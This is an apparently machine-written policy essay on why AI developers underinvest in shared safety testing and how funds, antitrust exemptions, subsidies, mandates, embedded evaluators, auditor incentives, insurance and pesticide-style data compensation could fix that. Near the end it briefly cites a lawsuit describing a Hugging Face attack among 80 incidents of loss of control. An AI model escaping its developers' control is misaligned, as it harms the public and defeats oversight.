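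The AI Safety Fund has held more than $10 million since it began in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The developers gave only part of that. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also lists philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and two rounds of grants. The first round, in 2024, paid only for research on models already in use, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, so it could not support tests before release. The Forum chose the grantees for the second round, announced in December 2025, from over 100 proposals.

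These sums are small. Ten million dollars would buy 5,000 training tasks at $2,000 each, and OpenAI's projected computing budget for research and development in 2026 was about 1,900 times the $10 million. Developers have been willing to put little into a shared fund, though they also pay for their own tests, so their total spending on testing is higher.

One possible reason is that developers outside a pool can use its tests for free. In the model, when some of the four developers form a pool, choose the spending that is best for its members and split the cost equally, the others add nothing.

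| Developers in the pool | Total spending | Each member keeps after costs | Each non-member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | None outside |

A member of the full pool keeps 4, but would keep 6 if it left and the other three stayed. A member of a pool of three would gain by leaving too, keeping 4 instead of 3. Only a pool of two would last without any threat, because a member that left would end the pool and could then keep at most 2.

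Members could change this by sharing tests only with each other. A developer outside the pool would then have to test alone and would keep 1, so all four would want to join. The public would lose if one stayed out anyway, because that developer would release models after far less testing.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a private channel for sharing information, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The Forum published an update in February 2026 on the threats and vulnerabilities they exchange. Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange works. Developers that learn more from each other but still decide alone how much to test will test less, so a sharing agreement also needs a promise about spending.

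### What competition law allows

American competition law may discourage developers from cooperating further. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the prospect of an investigation can deter developers even from a project that would survive a legal challenge. He suggests this may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's released models in 2025, though commercial secrecy would explain it equally well.

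The legal risk varies with what developers agree to do. Felstead's list of possible projects includes joint testing, reports of near misses, shared computing power and agreements to pause. Agreements to pause carry the most risk. Under one proposal, a developer whose model failed a safety threshold would tell its competitors, and all of them would stop work on that type of model until they had dealt with the danger. A court could treat this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is close to the centre of what the Sherman Act forbids. Competition law is therefore a bigger obstacle to pausing development than to sharing the cost of tests.

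Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It already tells courts to weigh the merits of joint research and limits what a successful plaintiff can collect, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could cover short, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger.
- Congress could copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks under a 2015 law.
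- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against the withdrawal.
- Developers could ask the Department of Justice for its opinion on a particular plan, which is slower and more of a burden for them.

Felstead cites no case in which enforcers acted against a safety project, so how much competition law holds developers back depends on what their lawyers fear. The law can also protect testing, because in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, competitors that learn little from each other do less research when they decide together how much to do. A safe exemption would cover agreements to share tests or to test more, but would let courts strike down agreements that cap testing.

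### Public money

A government can pay for safety tests itself. In the four-developer model, however, developers cut their own spending by the amount of any public grant smaller than 1 unit, so the total stays at 1. If the grant is larger, they spend nothing, so a government that wanted 16 units of testing would have to pay for all 16.

A developer receives a subsidy only if it also spends its own money. If the government pays half the cost of each unit, a developer acting alone stops when 1/√X = 0.5, at a total of X = 4 units.

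| Share of the cost that the government pays | Total spending | Government's part | Developers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 87.5% | 64 | 56 | 8 |

A subsidy covering three-quarters of the cost of safety testing closes the free-riding gap, and one covering seven-eighths closes both gaps. The subsidy has to be this high because each developer ignores three-quarters of the industry's benefit and all of the benefit to outsiders. The subsidy gives developers a reason to relabel ordinary product testing as safety testing, which officials would find hard to detect.

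Public money does not displace developers' own spending when it funds tests they would never run. Suppose a test protects only outsiders, who gain 8√X when X units are spent on it. Developers spend nothing on it, so every public unit adds to the total, and the best total is 16 units. Tests of whether a model helps with obscure crimes, whose victims could never trace the harm to the model, are closer to this case than tests for faults that annoy customers.

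The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of this kind for alignment research, a wider field than evaluation that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The government's announcement of February 2026, reproduced on the grants site Granted AI, put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute chose its first 60 projects from over 800 applications (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). OpenAI gave about a fifth of the money for research that any rival can read, which is more than a strict free-rider would give.

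Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo, that AI companies gain most from advanced models and so arguably should bear most of the cost of testing them. Who should design the tests is a separate question, because a company that tests its own product has a reason to make the test easy. Independent testers can have the same incentive if they need repeat business from the companies they examine.

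The memo compares four arrangements. A government institute can develop a test alone, develop it with hired experts, or give grants to outsiders, and a company can develop its own. The institute is the most independent and can use classified information, but it is expensive and does little to widen the field of testers. Grants encourage experiments and repeat studies, but quality control is weaker. Companies have the expertise and access, but they also have a conflict of interest.

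Thurnherr and colleagues propose asking first who is able to develop a given test and then which of those candidates is most suitable. Their criteria include:

- the expertise the test requires
- how secret the underlying information is
- how soon the harm could come
- whether the developer of the test has a reason to prevent that harm
- how much access to the model it needs
- what it costs

A government institute is probably best placed to write tests that draw on classified research on pathogens. A university could write the many biological tests that only check whether a model can give sound advice on laboratory methods, since these don't require security clearance. If a company plans to publish a model's weights so that anyone can retrain it, testers need to be able to retrain it too, because criminals will.

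The criterion about incentives matches the gap between 16 and 64. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, neither a company nor a contractor that depends on it has enough reason to test thoroughly, and the memo gives publicly accountable bodies a larger role.

### Laws that require testing

A legal duty to test can close both gaps, because it stops a developer from leaving the testing to a rival or ignoring the effects on outsiders. Setting the duty at the right level is harder. The table shows society's net gain when a law makes each of the four developers spend a fixed amount on testing.

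| Required spending per developer | If developers share everything they learn | If they share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 16 |
| 16 | 64 | 0 |

Requiring sixteen units of testing from each of the four developers is the best possible rule if every test serves all four. If developers don't share their tests, the same rule makes each one repeat the others' work, and the cost cancels out the whole benefit. A testing law is therefore worth much more if it also requires developers to share their tests.

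Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Felstead sees this as a way to raise the minimum standard for every developer at once. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Meta declined to sign it, but the Act still applies to Meta.

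The code lets a provider skip outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The code assumes providers know this much about their own models, but they would rarely know it about a rival's closed model. The rule therefore saves companies from repeating their own tests but offers little to those hoping to rely on a rival's.

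California's SB 813 would have rewarded testing instead of requiring it. In State Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain protection from some injury lawsuits. That protection is a private return, so it could attract developers that have no legal duty to test. It would also remove part of the legal threat that makes developers consider harm to outsiders. The public would gain only if certifiers demanded more testing than the fear of lawsuits already produces, and developers free to choose their certifier would have a reason to look for a lenient one.

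### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

The United States chose a voluntary approach in September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, and bring in an independent external auditor. A board committee at each company would oversee these measures.

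Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. By December, the White House had set dates instead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for the board committees to have met by then.

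A voluntary promise does not change any developer's costs or gains in the four-developer model. It could still help in the repeated version, where developers keep spending because they can see that the others do. Public deadlines make it easier to notice when a company has dropped out, but nothing in the Accord shows how much any company spends.

Some of the same companies had already gone further. In the essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said OpenAI would do the same.

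Both companies have since started to give this access, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models' behaviour or inner workings.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
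|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Four organisations, including six Apollo staff for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture | What OpenAI judges each assessment to need, such as training data, monitoring records and unreleased models |
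| What they can publish | METR's own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them in public | Apollo's two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms for METR at Anthropic. The terms for the pilots at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learned from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, though it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, but thinks they fall well short of the employee-like access that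 Altman promised.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is reviewing the claims about chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Reuters had earlier reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

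Who pays for evaluations is unsettled. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations and has discussed pilots in which non-profit evaluators would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies already run a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

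If non-profits fund their own evaluations, donors bear the cost and the developer gets an outside check for free. Some of the donations may replace money the developer would have spent on finding the same faults, just as a small public grant does in the model. But they still add something the developer's own testing doesn't, because outsiders can tell rivals and the public what they found.

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its goodwill. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. Apollo Research, which stands to gain from embedded evaluations, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential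 information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at about the same time, in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI linked the four assessments to its commitments under the Accord. But a company facing such a lawsuit also has a private reason to invite in credible outsiders, so the pledges may reflect the summer's incidents more than what developers would do in a quiet year.

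### Paying private auditors to look hard

Outside auditors help only if they are good, and good audits are expensive. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies, to study when a market of private auditors would work. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the law requires every company to use an auditor.

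Each auditor first chooses whether to invest in high-quality testing. A high-quality auditor often catches unsafe development, and a low-quality one never does. The companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how careful to be. Being careful takes money and time, and a careless company usually reaches the market first unless an auditor catches it and forces it to slow down. Without government support, a high-quality auditor loses 1 unit and a low-quality auditor breaks even, so auditors choose low quality.

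Paying every auditor the same amount doesn't help if the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones, because low-quality auditing is still cheaper. Bova et al. show that "Adversarial Incentives", which reward auditors for each unsafe company they catch, also fail. Companies that face a good auditor behave well, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops investing in quality, and companies go back to cutting corners.

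"Both Eyes Open: Vigilant Incentives Help Regulatory Markets Improve AI Safety" recommends paying auditors every time except when the government finds that an auditor missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. In a simplified example, suppose the reward is 2 and a high-quality audit costs 1. A high-quality auditor keeps 1, while a low-quality auditor keeps 2 if the government doesn't notice what it missed and nothing if it does. The high-quality auditor earns more only if the government notices more than half the time. With a reward of 5 and the same cost, the government would need to notice just over one missed case in five.

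The scheme therefore needs a government that watches the market well enough to catch bad auditors, can require companies to use an auditor, and has the money to pay. It also needs audits that detect enough to change what companies do. Where the danger is low, stricter auditing mostly slows down useful products. The benefit is also weaker when the market has only about ten companies, which is a serious limit because AI has fewer leading developers than that.

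The 2026 arrangements lack most of these conditions. Companies choose their own evaluators, and no official penalises an evaluator that misses something. METR has a reason to be thorough because it publishes its findings under its own name, which puts its reputation at risk. A firm that hopes to sell the developer other services has less reason to be thorough.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for an insurer of AI products, proposes that insurers do much of this checking. Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. An insurer can counter this by charging riskier companies more, making companies bear part of each loss, inspecting their work, refusing cover, or paying for safety research. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these measures outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages.

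He expects compulsory insurance to bring the largest gain for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. A company already loses business over everyday faults, but catastrophes are rare, easy to underestimate, and often do more damage than it could pay for. The developer worth $1 billion that could cause $10 billion of damage gained only a tenth of what a test was worth to the possible victims. If the law made it buy $10 billion of cover, and its premium exactly matched the risk, it would gain the test's full value.

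Premiums may not follow the risk. Trout lists past cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would cover the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies tend to exclude. He doubts that such an insurer would appear by itself and proposes a law to bring it about. The law would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else.

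A single insurer for everyone has a further advantage in the four-developer model. It would bear the losses of all four developers and gain from any test that made any of them safer, so it would want 16 units of testing. If it also had to pay for the outsiders' losses, it would want 64 units, which is the best total. No other arrangement here could give one party a financial reason to aim for that total.

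The developers that a mutual insurer inspects would also own it, and they could vote for low premiums and lenient inspections. Insurers have no record of losses from AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and none could pay for the worst ones. Trout's employer could gain from a law requiring developers to buy insurance, although he proposes a single specialised insurer instead of an open market for existing firms.

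### Making rivals pay for each other's test data

American pesticide law addresses free-riding. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company can't sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, which requires test data on matters such as its effects on health and wildlife. A second company that wants to sell a product with the same active ingredient can either repeat the tests at great expense or offer to pay for the first company's data and rely on that.

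Congress settled the main terms in 1978:

- For ten years after registering a new active ingredient, a company can refuse to let rivals rely on its data.
- After that, and until 15 years after the company submitted the data, a rival may rely on them if it offers compensation.
- Once the 15 years are over, rivals may rely on the data for free.

If the two companies can't agree on a sum within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. A rival that won't take part or won't pay loses its registration, and a data owner that won't take part loses its right to payment. The EPA doesn't delay the rival's registration during the dispute.

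A 1972 version of the scheme left the EPA to set the compensation, and lawsuits over payment and trade secrets slowed it down. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million on such data and argued that the government had taken its property by letting rivals use the data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that the data could be property, but found that a company that submitted data after the 1978 law knew the terms and so could not claim that its property had been taken. A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the court upheld the scheme's compulsory arbitration.

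FIFRA sets no method for calculating the payment. Data owners tend to ask for a share of what the rival gains by getting to market sooner, while rivals offer a share of the testing costs. In an early case between Stauffer and PPG, the arbitrators awarded Stauffer part of its testing costs plus a royalty on PPG's sales.

The law also covers tests nobody has run yet. When the EPA demands new data on a pesticide already on sale, every company that sells it must run the tests, help pay for them, or lose its registration. Companies have responded by forming joint task forces. In one, formed around 1990, more than 30 companies shared the cost of studies of how far sprays drift in the wind.

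In the four-developer model, a rule that split the cost of every test equally would cut each developer's cost per unit to 0.25. Each would then want total spending to reach 16, where 1/√X = 0.25. Compensation closes the free-riding gap but does nothing to protect outsiders. Under FIFRA, the EPA protects them through its power to decide how much testing a pesticide needs before anyone may sell it.

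Several parts of this arrangement would not suit AI models. Two pesticides with the same active ingredient should be about equally toxic to fish, but even two models from one developer can behave very differently in the same test. A developer that paid to use a rival's test would therefore still have to run it on its own model. Fifteen years is also far too long for tests that may stop being informative in two, and a ten-year right to refuse would keep good safety tests from developers that need them. AI developers in the United States also have no registration to lose, so one that didn't want to pay could decline to test.

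The EPA's role as keeper of the data would transfer better to AI. A rival company can rely on data in the agency's file without necessarily seeing it. A government institute could likewise keep a test secret, so that no developer could train on the questions, and run it on each developer's model. It could charge every developer a share of the cost of writing the test, so that none would benefit without paying.

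Under FIFRA, a company that buys a registered ingredient and mixes it into its own product also doesn't have to supply data on that ingredient. Similarly, a travel agency that builds a chatbot on a developer's model could rely on the developer's tests and test only what it added.

Arbitrators would still have to divide the bill. Take the case in which total spending of X on testing gains one developer 5√X and the other three √X each. If each pays a quarter, the large developer wants total spending of 100 and the small ones want 4, so they will disagree about how much to test. If each pays in proportion to what it gains, five-eighths for the large developer and an eighth for each of the others, all four want 16. Revenue might serve as a rough measure of those gains, since developers would understate their gains if asked.
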